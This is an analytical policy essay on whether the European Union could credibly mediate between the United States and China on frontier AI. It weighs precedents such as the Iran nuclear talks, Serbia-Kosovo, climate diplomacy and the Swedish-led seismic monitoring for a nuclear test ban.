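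Alcaro (2021) argues in *The Transatlantic Dimension of Europe's Nuclear Diplomacy with Iran* that most accounts underrate these early talks. Iran gave the IAEA wider inspection powers and froze enrichment for about two years, a concession it did not repeat even in the 2015 deal.

The talks broke down over what should follow the freeze. Washington endorsed the European effort but would accept only a permanent end to enrichment. The E3 discussed letting Iran keep a small programme, then dropped the idea for fear of losing American support. They also planned to offer Iran a modern reactor that would be hard to misuse for weapons, but abandoned that plan after the Bush administration signalled that the French company expected to supply it could see its American business suffer. The offer they finally made in 2005 was, in Alcaro's words, "as long on demands as it was short on incentives". Iran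 rejected it and was enriching uranium again by early 2006.

The United States did not take part in the talks, but it largely decided what the Europeans could offer. An EU envoy who wanted to offer China Dutch chipmaking machines would have the same problem.

From 2006 the E3 and the EU worked in a group with the United States, China and Russia, and helped to write the sanctions against Iran, which made them closer to a party to the dispute than a mediator. But Alcaro credits them with changing how Washington framed the dispute. Bush had treated talks as an undeserved reward for an "evil" regime. The Europeans presented the issue as a correctable breach of Iran's obligations, which made it easier for an American president to justify talks.

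Catherine Ashton, Solana's successor, kept contacts going through several inconclusive rounds of talks from 2010. The breakthrough came through Oman, where American and Iranian officials met secretly in 2013 and worked out the outline of a deal. The French resented not being told. Federica Mogherini, who succeeded Ashton in late 2014, spoke to the Iranians for the group, chaired the full meetings and reportedly negotiated the wording of some sections herself. She was both communicator and formulator, in Zartman and Touval's terms, though the Americans and Iranians had already settled the outline.

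The EU had considerable leverage over Iran. It had been Iran's main trading partner, and in 2012 it banned Iranian oil and gas when member states were still importing about 600,000 barrels of oil a day. The United States was offering only limited concessions, so the prospect of resuming normal trade with Europe was one of Iran's main reasons to sign. Under the deal of July 2015, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment for 10 to 15 years and special inspections for up to 25. The IAEA, which had trained staff and decades of practice, carried out the inspections. No comparable agency exists for AI, so a European mediator would have to help create one or do the checking itself.

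The deal held for less than three years before Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. To keep trade going, the E3 set up a barter system called Instex, which moved no money between Europe and Iran. It was meant at first only for humanitarian goods that American sanctions did not formally cover, but European companies stayed away. Instex handled a single transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. The EU had promised Iran economic benefits that the United States could cancel. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in May 2019.

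### Carrying texts in Vienna

When Joe Biden tried to revive the Iran nuclear deal in April 2021, Iran refused to meet American officials. According to The Algemeiner's *EU Envoy Optimistic on Iran Nuclear Talks, European Powers Prudent*, the deal's remaining members met in a Vienna hotel while the American delegation stayed in another across the street. Enrique Mora, a senior EU diplomat, carried proposals between them. This is the nearest precedent for what supporters of European mediation want the EU to do between Washington and Beijing.

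The 2015 Iran deal had made the EU's High Representative coordinator of the commission that oversaw it, so the EU did not have to compete for the job of mediator, and both sides could use Mora without choosing a new go-between. An EU envoy on AI would have no such existing role.

A United States Institute of Peace timeline lists eight rounds of talks between 6 April 2021 and 11 March 2022, with a gap of more than five months after Iranians elected a harder-line president, Ebrahim Raisi. At the end of the fourth round, Mora said he was "quite sure that there will be a final agreement". Two more days of indirect talks in Doha in June 2022 ended without the progress his team had hoped for, according to The Times of Israel's *Renewed Iran talks end without significant progress, says EU mediator*. In July Josep Borrell, then High Representative, proposed his own compromise text. Reuters reported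 that in August Mora was again shuttling between Iran's negotiator, Ali Bagheri Kani, and the American envoy, Robert Malley. The talks collapsed in September.

The problem seems to have been Iran's demands rather than poor communication. Iran wanted a guarantee that the next American president would not abandon the deal as Trump had, but Biden could not bind his successor. It also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Borrell could look for better wording, but he could not supply the guarantee or instruct the inspectors. A new American president could just as easily abandon a predecessor's AI agreement, whoever had mediated it.

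By mid-2023 Washington and Tehran were bypassing the EU and talking indirectly through Oman. The Stimson Center's *Is the EU condemning itself to irrelevance on the Iran nuclear file* describes the EU's role by then as "very secondary".

### Restoring sanctions, and losing the role

Europe's own quarrel with Iran had grown by then. In autumn 2022 the Iranian government violently suppressed mass protests, and Russia began using Iranian drones against Ukrainian cities. The EU imposed sanctions in response, and nuclear diplomacy was no longer its overriding aim.

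In March 2025, Chatham House's *The US and Iran are on the road to escalation* still urged Europe to create a way out, noting that the E3 and the EU had been "bridge builders" for more than a decade. But when Trump opened talks with Iran that April, Oman mediated. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. European ministers met Iran's foreign minister in Geneva during the fighting. Trump dismissed the effort, saying Iran wanted to talk to the United States, not Europe. Rasanah's *Navigating a Fragile Balance* calls the EU a "junior partner" to the Trump administration in that crisis.

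The E3 could still restore the old UN sanctions, because the Security Council resolution endorsing the 2015 deal let a participant do so without facing a veto from any permanent member. In August 2025 the three governments started this "snapback" procedure. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran resumed talks with Washington, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. They judged that Iran had not met these conditions, and the UN sanctions returned in late September, followed by the EU's own. Russia and China objected that the snapback was illegal.

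The Europeans had serious grounds for triggering snapback, since Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade. But they could use the threat only once, and carrying it out made them enforcers in the dispute they had tried to mediate. The EU could face a similar choice over AI if it brokered a deal and then found that a Chinese or American laboratory had breached it.

War followed in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Qatar and Pakistan have led the mediation since, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). A ceasefire came in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. EconoTimes' *Pakistan Says It Will Continue Efforts to Restart U.S.-Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister calls the memorandum the only route to a settlement. Iranian negotiators spent at least three days with Qatari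 mediators in Doha around the start of November, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran, Qatari mediators hold third day of talks to end US-Iran war* (2026). On 26 November Iran's foreign minister said both mediating countries were still passing on ideas and suggestions (APA's *Iran's FM*, 2026). This work is much like what Mora did in Vienna, but the EU has had no visible part in it.

Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, so closeness to Washington did not rule it out as a mediator. That is mildly encouraging for Europe, because it suggests that Beijing might also tolerate a mediator with American ties. But unlike the Europeans, neither Qatar nor Pakistan had just reimposed sanctions on one of the parties. Qatar and Pakistan have not ended the conflict, and the talks have been stuck for months, with Washington and Tehran still disagreeing over the Strait of Hormuz. There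 is therefore no reason to think that the EU lost the role through lack of skill.

### Serbia and Kosovo

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and Serbia still regards it as its own territory. The EU had a clear invitation to mediate between them. In September 2010 Serbia and the EU's member states sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomed the EU's readiness to facilitate talks, and Kosovo's government agreed to take part. The talks began in March 2011 with practical matters such as customs, border management and university diplomas. Ashton later brought the two prime ministers together, and in April 2013 they agreed on how to govern the mainly Serb north of Kosovo. Serbian police there would join Kosovo's force, and Kosovo would let Serb-majority municipalities form an association.

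*Mediating International Conflicts* (Bergmann and Niemann, 2015), the best-known study of EU mediation, examines the EU-mediated talks between Serbia and Kosovo. It rates the EU's effectiveness as medium, both in achieving its own aims and in settling the issues in dispute. It considers how the EU's leverage, strategy and internal coherence, and the circumstances of the conflict, explain this result. The EU succeeded mainly because Serbia and Kosovo both hoped to join it, and it rewarded them for compromising. Disagreement within the EU and resistance in northern Kosovo limited its effectiveness.

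*What the Belgrade-Pristina dialogue says about the EU's role*, Bergmann and Niemann's (2015) summary of their study, describes how directly the EU rewarded Serbia for reaching an agreement with Kosovo in April 2013. Within days, the European Commission recommended opening membership negotiations with Serbia. Timing also helped. When the talks began in 2011, the International Court of Justice had recently advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not break international law, and Serbia had no national election until 2012. Because the study covers only one case over two years, it cannot show how much each factor contributed. Bergmann and Niemann suggested next studying conflicts where membership was a more distant prospect.

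The agreements proved hard to carry out. Ten years later Kosovo had still not created the association of municipalities. In February 2023 Borrell and the EU's special representative, Miroslav Lajčák, persuaded the two leaders to accept a new text, and in March they settled how to implement it. Under the text, each side would recognise the other's passports and number plates, Serbia would stop opposing Kosovo's membership of international organisations, and Kosovo would give its Serbs a degree of self-management. But Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, would not sign the document. That September Serb gunmen killed a Kosovo police officer, and by the end of 2024 neither government had carried out its main commitments.

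Five member states (Cyprus, Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain) do not recognise Kosovo. Their position probably made the EU more acceptable to Serbia, since the Union as a whole took no view on Kosovo's status. This fits the finding in *Leanings and Dealings* that organisations whose members support both sides make better mediators. But every member state has to agree before a country can join the EU, so Kosovo had less reason than Serbia to believe it would be allowed in. Borrell being from Spain and Lajčák from Slovakia added to this problem. A similar split over China might reassure Beijing while leaving Washington unsure that the EU could keep its promises.

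### What could replace the promise of membership

Researchers have since compared Kosovo with conflicts where the EU had less to offer. *The EU as International Mediator* (Bergmann, Haastrup and colleagues, 2018) introduces case studies with mixed results, and *Version 2.0* (Haastrup, Bergmann and colleagues, 2019) presents policy lessons from them.

| Case | What the EU could offer | What happened |
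|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Kosovo | Progress towards membership | Several agreements, then deadlock |
| Bosnia, with the United States | Progress towards membership, on conditions that Bosnian leaders did not find convincing | No tangible result |
| Egypt after the 2011 uprising | Trade and aid, which were hard to deliver | Little influence |
| Israel and the Palestinians | Aid, and association agreements with both | No substantive result; Israelis saw the EU as biased against them |

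The Bosnian case shows that the prospect of EU membership is not always enough. Local leaders could tell that the EU would not endanger peace in the region by punishing them. An EU threat to reduce trade with China or the United States over AI would be even harder to believe, because less trade would hurt Europeans too.

Haastrup and colleagues also warn about "artificial incentives". A government may sign mainly to collect a reward from the mediator, then lose interest once it has the reward or stops expecting it. Kosovo fits this pattern. Bergmann compares three cases in *The European Union as International Mediator* and is more positive. He finds that EU mediation makes renewed escalation less likely and helps to settle some issues, but its effectiveness depends mainly on conditional rewards and diplomatic pressure. These are qualitative studies of a few conflicts, most of them in or near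 Europe, so they offer little direct evidence about talks between two great powers.

The obvious substitute for membership is access to the European market, but it would give the EU much less influence. The EU buys more than 60% of Serbia's goods exports, compared with roughly 15% of China's and 18% of America's. If the EU offered concessions that raised each country's sales to Europe by 5%, total goods exports would rise by about 3% for Serbia, 0.75% for China and 0.9% for America. Neither China nor America is likely to accept limits on its most important technology in return for an increase in exports of less than 1%.

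As in the Iran talks, the EU mediated with a great power in the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, whose country held the Council presidency, flew to Moscow and Tbilisi and brokered a ceasefire within days. The EU had little leverage over Russia. It suspended talks on a partnership agreement that September and resumed them in the autumn, although Russia had by then recognised two breakaway Georgian regions as independent states. But the EU could offer speed and a mediator with better access to Moscow than the Americans, who were close to Georgia.

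The EU also sent about 200 unarmed monitors to Georgia and has since co-chaired talks in Geneva on the conflict with the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Large-scale fighting has not resumed, though the monitors may not be the reason. Russia and the local authorities have kept them out of the two regions where most of the Russian troops are. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because European inspectors would likewise depend on Washington and Beijing for access to American and Chinese laboratories.

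In the Georgian war, both sides already had reasons to stop fighting, and a mediator could help them stop quickly. Without such reasons to agree, good drafting may achieve little, as the EU found when the major powers never adopted its draft code of conduct for space activities.

### Climate: leading and mediating at once

The EU has more experience of working with the United States and China together on climate change than on any other issue. This went badly at the Copenhagen summit in 2009, where Barack Obama settled the final accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa without any European in the room.

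Bäckstrand and Elgström (2013) compare the failure at Copenhagen with the Durban summit two years later. They argue that at Copenhagen the EU had unrealistic expectations and failed to build coalitions that could bridge the gap between the main blocs. At Durban it allied with developing countries that also wanted binding rules for all the large emitters, and explored compromises with China and the United States, either of which could have blocked a deal. The EU also promised to accept an extension of the Kyoto Protocol, the older climate treaty, if the others agreed to negotiate a new one. They did, and the talks led to the Paris Agreement of 2015. Bäckstrand and Elgström call the EU a "leadiator", both a leader and a mediator. *The European Union and the Paris Agreement* (2017) finds that the EU consolidated this role in Paris.

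Parker and Karlsson (2017) report on surveys at eight climate summits before the Paris Agreement. Respondents from outside the EU were less likely than Europeans to see the EU as a leader, although it still ranked among the main leaders, alongside China and the United States.

The climate talks show that a government can promote its own policy and still broker compromises. But the EU had advantages in them that it lacks in AI. It was a large emitter, so its conditional promise to extend Kyoto mattered to other countries. A promise to limit European frontier models would matter much less, because there are so few. And with almost 200 governments negotiating, the EU could gain influence by assembling a coalition, which does not work in a negotiation between two. Obama and Xi Jinping announced a climate agreement between the United States and China in November 2014 after months of direct talks,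 without a European mediator.

Since 2017 the EU has also convened regular ministerial meetings on climate with China and Canada. The first took place in Montreal that September, three months after Trump said he would withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement. Ministers and officials from about 30 governments attended, as did an American official. The 2024 meeting took place in Wuhan. The meetings kept the large emitters talking about how to carry out the agreement.

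China helps to run these meetings, so the EU is not mediating between China and anyone else. The meetings also did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement, which it left in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A similar AI forum with China and Canada would be easier to arrange than mediation because it would not need Washington's consent. It could produce shared definitions or testing methods, but it could not settle anything between the United States and China if the Americans stayed away.

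### Ukraine: asking for a seat

The United States is the mediator in the talks on Ukraine, and European governments want to take part because their security is at stake. Earlier, in February 2014, the French, German and Polish foreign ministers helped broker a deal between Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, and the opposition, but Yanukovych fled Kyiv the next day. France and Germany then mediated between Ukraine and Russia until the full-scale invasion of 2022. Since then the EU has paid for Ukrainian weapons and sanctioned Russia, so it can no longer mediate between them.

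When American, Russian and Ukrainian envoys met in Abu Dhabi in autumn 2026, officials from several European countries held discussions nearby, according to *The European Union says Europe will send a team of diplomats* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Russia did not want the Europeans in the talks and complained that they were financing and arming Ukraine. Then on 12 November the American envoy Jared Kushner said, "We cannot conclude this deal without the Europeans being at the table."

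The Europeans have influence over a settlement in Ukraine because they pay for much of the country's defence and will decide whether it joins the EU. A settlement would be hard to carry out against their will. Washington and Beijing could carry out most AI agreements without European help, so they are less likely to give Europe a role in negotiating them.

The Europeans won the promise of a place in the talks, then argued over who should fill it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they were squabbling "like spiders in a jar". Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wanted a single envoy and complained of uncoordinated initiatives, including a call that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister made to Vladimir Putin in October. Euronews' *EU brings Italy and Poland into peace talks* (2026) describes mounting pressure for one envoy, but EU leaders chose a team on 13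 November.

Euronews includes NATO in the team, but von der Leyen listed only the two EU institutions and five national governments. Meduza's *Europe taps national security advisers to represent the continent* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that national security advisers will attend. The news site EUobserver thought the decision mostly formalised an existing arrangement, according to Zhao, Zhang and Gao's *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (2026).

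Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative, had argued earlier that day that she was the legitimate representative, but Moscow considers her too hostile, as The Brussels Times' *Europe picks its team for peace talks on Ukraine* (2026) reports. If EU leaders will not let her speak for them alone on Ukraine, the continent's largest war, Washington and Beijing could reasonably question how far her envoy would speak for those leaders on AI.

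### Can the EU speak with one voice?

The EU has no formal procedure for appointing mediators, as Bergmann and colleagues point out. High Representatives, special representatives, heads of EU delegations, the country holding the Council presidency and members of the European Parliament have all mediated on its behalf. National ambassadors on the EU's Political and Security Committee discuss these efforts and shape the mediators' mandates. This flexibility allows a quick response, but it can also leave the parties unsure who has the authority to speak for the EU.

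The EU held together on Iran for almost 20 years. Three large countries and the High Representative negotiated, and the other governments mostly went along, though some resented it. The narrow aim helped, because countries that wanted more trade with Iran and countries that wanted to confront it could both support a deal to keep it from getting a nuclear bomb. The negotiators also kept the nuclear talks separate from disputes over human rights and Iran's role in other wars, until the events of 2022 made that impossible.

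AI would be harder to separate from other disputes than Iran's nuclear programme was. Chip controls affect ASML, Dutch security policy, relations with Washington and Russia's access to electronics. An agreement on reporting escaped AI models would be narrow enough to negotiate separately, but one that traded access to chips for limits on training would not.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the UN General Assembly in September 2026, where, according to García Herrero, eight EU member states backed a call for control of frontier models. That is well short of a qualified majority, let alone the unanimity that common foreign policy normally needs. The other 19 did not necessarily oppose the call, since some may have disliked the wording or preferred to act through the EU. Even so, Washington and Beijing have little reason to think, from such limited support, that Europe has a settled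 position on frontier AI.

A mediator does not strictly need a common position, however. The 27 governments could disagree about how dangerous frontier models are and still agree to let an envoy carry proposals between the United States and China, much as they disagree about Kosovo's independence but support its talks with Serbia. They would need one only if the envoy had to promise something on Europe's behalf, such as market access, inspectors or money.

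## Earlier talks on dangerous technology and the third parties that helped

The best precedent for a European role in AI talks may come from Sweden, nearly two decades before it joined the EU. Swedish scientists helped Washington and Moscow work out how to detect secret nuclear tests, though they carried no offers between the two governments and had no leverage over either. Their work was closer to the verification service CFG wants Europe to supply than anything EU envoys did over Iran or Kosovo.

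### Nuclear testing from 1957 to 1963

In September 1957 the United States set off a small nuclear device called Rainier under the Nevada desert. It was the first underground test to keep all its radioactive products in the ground, so foreign governments could no longer rely on fallout to detect tests and would need seismometers, which record waves travelling through the earth. The range at which seismometers could detect a test immediately became a political issue. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected Rainier only within 400 kilometres, then raised the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested. Console, an Italian seismologist who took part in later talks, notes that even the new figure rested on a doubtful recording from Alaska.

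Experts from East and West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, without a third party's help, to determine what a system for monitoring nuclear tests could detect. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA article, Scoville describes one Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada facing the Soviet Union and three of its allies. He writes that Western delegates kept the question of halting tests off the agenda, but politics still influenced the technical talks throughout. The experts settled on a network of 160 to 170 stations on land, which they expected to identify 90% of earthquakes as powerful as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the other 10%, which Soviet experts estimated at about 20 events a year and American experts at 100.

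President Eisenhower responded by offering to negotiate a test ban based on the experts' report, and to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did not resume testing. But new underground tests in Nevada that October showed that small explosions were much harder to identify than the experts had assumed. Time magazine reported that Soviet negotiators insisted on the original network and for months refused even to listen to the new evidence. When scientists from the two countries debated the data in 1959, they mostly interpreted it in ways that suited their own governments. No one outside the two blocs had the standing to re-examine the figures, and the network was never built.

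Eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament conference tried to break the deadlock: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). In a memorandum of 16 April 1962, they proposed using national observation posts instead of an international network. A commission of scientists from several countries would study the data and ask a government to explain any suspicious event. That government could invite the commission to inspect the site. Zartman and Touval would call the eight "formulators".

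The eight nations did not make clear in their memorandum whether a government had to accept an inspection. The Soviet delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that Moscow accepted national posts as a basis for agreement, and Soviet diplomats treated inspection as something a government could decline. The Americans called that a misreading. The vague wording let each side claim the memorandum for its own position, although vagueness can also help rivals start talking. The eight still influenced how the powers argued. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, American diplomats advised that any new American move should be "at least superficially" related to the eight nations' proposals.

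In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a narrower treaty among themselves. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Underground tests, the issue the eight had tried to settle, remained legal.

### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. This mostly produces compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which also produces strong shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. A signal with strong compressional waves and weak shear waves therefore looks more like an explosion than an earthquake.

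Seismologists can also tell explosions from earthquakes by the ground's first movement and by depth. An explosion first pushes the ground outward at every station, while an earthquake pushes it away from the source in some directions and pulls it toward the source in others. Many earthquakes begin tens of kilometres down, deeper than anyone could place a bomb.

These methods work less well on weak signals, because background noise hides the shear waves and fewer stations record the event. In 1976 a British delegate in Geneva described an "area of darkness" below a magnitude of a little over 4, where seismologists could hardly ever tell explosions from earthquakes. He argued that a government could in some circumstances keep a 50-kiloton explosion, more than three times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, below that magnitude (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven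 Hundred and Fourth Meeting*, 1976), but other delegations were not convinced.

Because seismic waves cross borders, a small country could gather its own evidence of nuclear tests. Norway let the United States pay for NORSAR, a large array of seismometers in the south-east of the country. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had detected every test.

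Sweden also had experts on nuclear weapons, because its defence research institute had once been assigned to develop a Swedish bomb. From 1972 the institute gave technical support to Sweden's disarmament diplomats, and many of the former weapons researchers moved into disarmament work, as VERTIC's *Science a force multiplier for disarmament* (2019) recounts. Fey and Ramsay's theorem implies that a mediator who knows only what the parties say can add little, but the Swedes had their own instruments and could judge for themselves what a weapons designer might want to hide.

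### The Group of Scientific Experts

Console reports that two researchers at the Swedish institute, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left a 1973 experts' meeting convinced that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. In April 1976 Sweden formally proposed a continuing group of government scientists under the Geneva conference, which set it up that July.

The Swedes kept the group's task narrow. The group would specify the stations, data and methods that global monitoring needed, and estimate what such a system could detect. It would leave governments to decide whether that was good enough to verify a test ban. A government could therefore send its seismologists without conceding anything about a treaty. Britain welcomed the Swedish proposal, even though it was insisting that no country could verify a complete ban with its own seismometers alone.

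By 1978 the group had designed a network of more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process it. Stations would routinely send measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and full recordings only on request. In the first worldwide trial, in 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries supplied data to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington (Dahlman, 2013, *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*). The United States and the Soviet Union thus each had their own centre and did not have to rely on the Swedish one for results. Sixty countries took part in the last trial, which began in 1995 and used a single centre near Washington. The centre's software later went to the test-ban organisation in Vienna.

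Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, thinks its official status made governments more willing to pay for stations. He also credits its continuity, since it had only two chairmen in 20 years, both Swedish. He has an interest in praising a body he led, but the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty follows the group's 1978 design.

Sweden could not have done this alone, because other countries supplied most of the stations and the Americans hosted the final centre. The seismologists did not create the political will for a treaty either. They had a basic design by 1978, but governments did not begin full negotiations until 1994, after the Cold War had ended. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States and China, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the monitoring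 network.

### An American accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and of muffling its tests by exploding bombs in large underground cavities. China called the accusation groundless. The CTBTO's network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test, but the CTBTO said it could not determine their cause. The network can identify tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller.

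NORSAR had also detected a signal from around Lop Nur, China's former test site. The compressional waves were strong, as they would be in an explosion, but an earthquake recorded by only one good station can look the same. NORSAR therefore said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

A rough calculation shows why the data could not settle the matter. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use a formula like this one:

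magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

By this formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. But Liang reports that a cavity in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real explosion could have been about 110 to 220 tonnes, which is large enough to help a country improve its weapons. The formula comes from much larger explosions, so these figures are only a guide. The signal could have come from a minor earthquake or a militarily useful test.

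An on-site inspection might have settled the dispute, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The monitors' answer did not end the dispute, though neither government could claim their support. NORSAR had examined the event separately and reached the same conclusion, which made the monitors' answer easier to believe than a European investigator's "inconclusive" might be in an AI dispute.

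### Scientific bridges between the blocs

Some scientific contacts did not aim at a treaty. In October 1972, scientific organisations from 12 countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser, and Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet official, had led the negotiations. The members were academies and similar bodies rather than governments, so East and West Germans could both join before the two states had settled their relations. Howard Raiffa, an American, was the first director, and Gvishiani chaired the council. Austria hosted the institute in a former imperial palace that it provided at Laxenburg, near Vienna.

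IIASA's researchers studied energy, water and pollution, and avoided weapons research. One of their most useful products was a computer model of how the pollution that causes acid rain crosses borders. European governments used it in negotiating limits on sulphur emissions in 1994. Because researchers from East and West had worked on the model, it was harder to dismiss as one bloc's propaganda. But IIASA did nothing directly to slow the arms race, and politics still affected it. The Reagan administration ended American government support in the early 1980s, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had to take over the US membership.

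The Pugwash conferences, which dealt with weapons, are named after the Canadian village where scientists from both blocs first met in 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could operate on each power's territory without foreign staff. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kennedy that he would accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

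Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said three inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and Washington asked for eight to ten, then came down to seven. A trusted official go-between might have caught the misunderstanding earlier, although the gap between three and seven was also a real disagreement. An idea from an unofficial Pugwash meeting had reached the Soviet leadership within three months, but the scientists had no authority to settle the number of inspections. The scientists in today's unofficial AI dialogues are in much the same position.

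### The EU's code of conduct for outer space

The EU has tried once before to write rules that the United States and China would both accept for a dangerous technology. It proposed a voluntary code for activities in outer space in 2007, the year China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and scattered more than 3,000 pieces of debris. Under the December 2008 draft, states would promise not to damage space objects deliberately, to limit debris, and to consult one another about risks.

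The United States supported the idea of an international space code more than it supported the EU's draft. In January 2012 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that the United States would work with the EU on a code, but would not accept one that constrained its national security activities in any way. Ellen Tauscher, a senior State Department official, had said days earlier that the EU draft was "too restrictive", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Backs Efforts to Draft Space Code*. A colleague then said she had been referring to the process more than the substance. India and others complained that the EU had not let them help write the draft.

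After three rounds of consultations, the EU invited governments to New York to negotiate from 27 to 31 July 2015, and representatives of 109 states came. According to The Space Review's *The International Code of Conduct*, some objected that the EU had no UN mandate to negotiate, even though the meeting was in a UN building, and the chair had to turn it into a consultation. Others insisted that if the UN General Assembly granted a mandate, any country should be free to propose a rival text.

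Governments also disagreed about where to negotiate. The Conference on Disarmament had been deadlocked for years, and the UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space did not deal with military matters. *Chair's Summary* (Marchisio, 2015) concluded that talks under a General Assembly mandate had the most support. The EU accepted this, but the code made no further progress.

China and Russia also objected to the substance of the code. They wanted it to cover only peaceful activities, and they said that a clause reaffirming the right of self-defence could open the way to weapons in space. They preferred their own draft treaty, which would ban weapons placed in space but not missiles fired at satellites from the ground, and had no provisions for verification. *China's Position on a Code of Conduct in Space* (2017), a paper by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission,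 argued that this position let China go on developing anti-satellite weapons while appearing to support disarmament. The commission advises Congress and is suspicious of Beijing, but the draft treaty does leave out ground-launched missiles.

Michael Krepon, an American arms-control specialist who supported the EU's space code of conduct, thought its critics mainly wanted to delay it. But he conceded in Arms Control Wonk's *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (2015) that they were right about how it was drafted. The EU had kept the code out of the UN to avoid the consensus rule, which had held up an arms-control treaty for almost two decades. This was a sensible way to write a text quickly, but it gave Beijing and Moscow a respectable reason to reject the result.

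In 1976 Sweden asked other governments to help decide which technical questions to study, whereas the EU brought them a nearly complete set of rules for space. The EU would risk the same complaint if it offered the AI Act as a draft treaty. A better process might still have failed, because the United States and China would still have wanted to keep their military options open in space.

### Export-control groups

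In the South China Morning Post, Williams and Rudolf cited export-control groups, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, as a precedent for European diplomacy. Wassenaar's members, now 42 states, have coordinated export controls on conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses since 1996. They agree by consensus on which items to control, and each government then issues its own licences. The United States, Russia and nearly all EU member states belong, but China does not.

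In these groups, suppliers agree on what to withhold from other countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a somewhat better precedent because China joined it in 2004, and it shows that rivals can cooperate to keep a technology from spreading. Washington and Beijing might likewise agree to keep the most dangerous AI models away from terrorists. On AI chips, however, China is the customer that the suppliers want to restrict. Europe's experience with export controls gives it technical knowledge useful for drafting an agreement, but Chinese officials would hardly see that experience as preparation for neutral mediation.

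### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Swedish seismologists showed that technical work can begin long before governments want a treaty. American, Chinese and European specialists could similarly define AI incidents and test monitoring equipment without committing their governments to limits on AI training. If the United States and China each ran the tests on their own equipment, as the Soviet Union and the United States did with seismic data, neither would have to rely on the Europeans to be honest.

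But no known signal reveals an AI training run the way a seismic wave reveals a nuclear test. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that satellites can detect, but from outside, training a new model can look much like answering questions from millions of users. European monitors would therefore need access to sites in the United States and China, whereas Norwegians could record Soviet tests from Norway. The traces an escaped model left in European computers would not show whether someone had broken a limit on training.

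Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, which would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Inspectors might catch a laboratory training a forbidden model, but they would have little hope of finding every copy afterwards.

Private companies hold most of the knowledge that an AI monitoring group would need. In 1976 governments employed the bomb designers and paid for many of the seismic stations, so a group of government scientists had what it needed. A similar group on AI would need help from companies such as OpenAI and Moonshot, which have trade secrets to protect from each other. Europe has some specialists, notably at Mistral, but few who have trained a frontier model, so it has no real equivalent of Sweden's former weapons researchers.

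Any limits would also go out of date quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, as DeepSeek did with V3, whereas a kiloton is the same amount of energy today as in 1958. Negotiators would have to keep revising any threshold, which American and Soviet scientists failed to do after the Nevada tests of 1958. The Group of Scientific Experts had 20 years to develop its system, but at the 2.4-fold annual growth that CFG reports, the cost of training a frontier model would rise about 14-fold in three years.

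## What a credible European role would require, and who else could fill it

The United States and China would want answers about an AI accident within weeks, so a European body could help only if it already had staff, equipment and legal protections when they asked. Past cases suggest six conditions for a credible European role. A host would have to meet only a few of them, while investigators and inspectors would have to meet all six.

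### Six conditions for credibility

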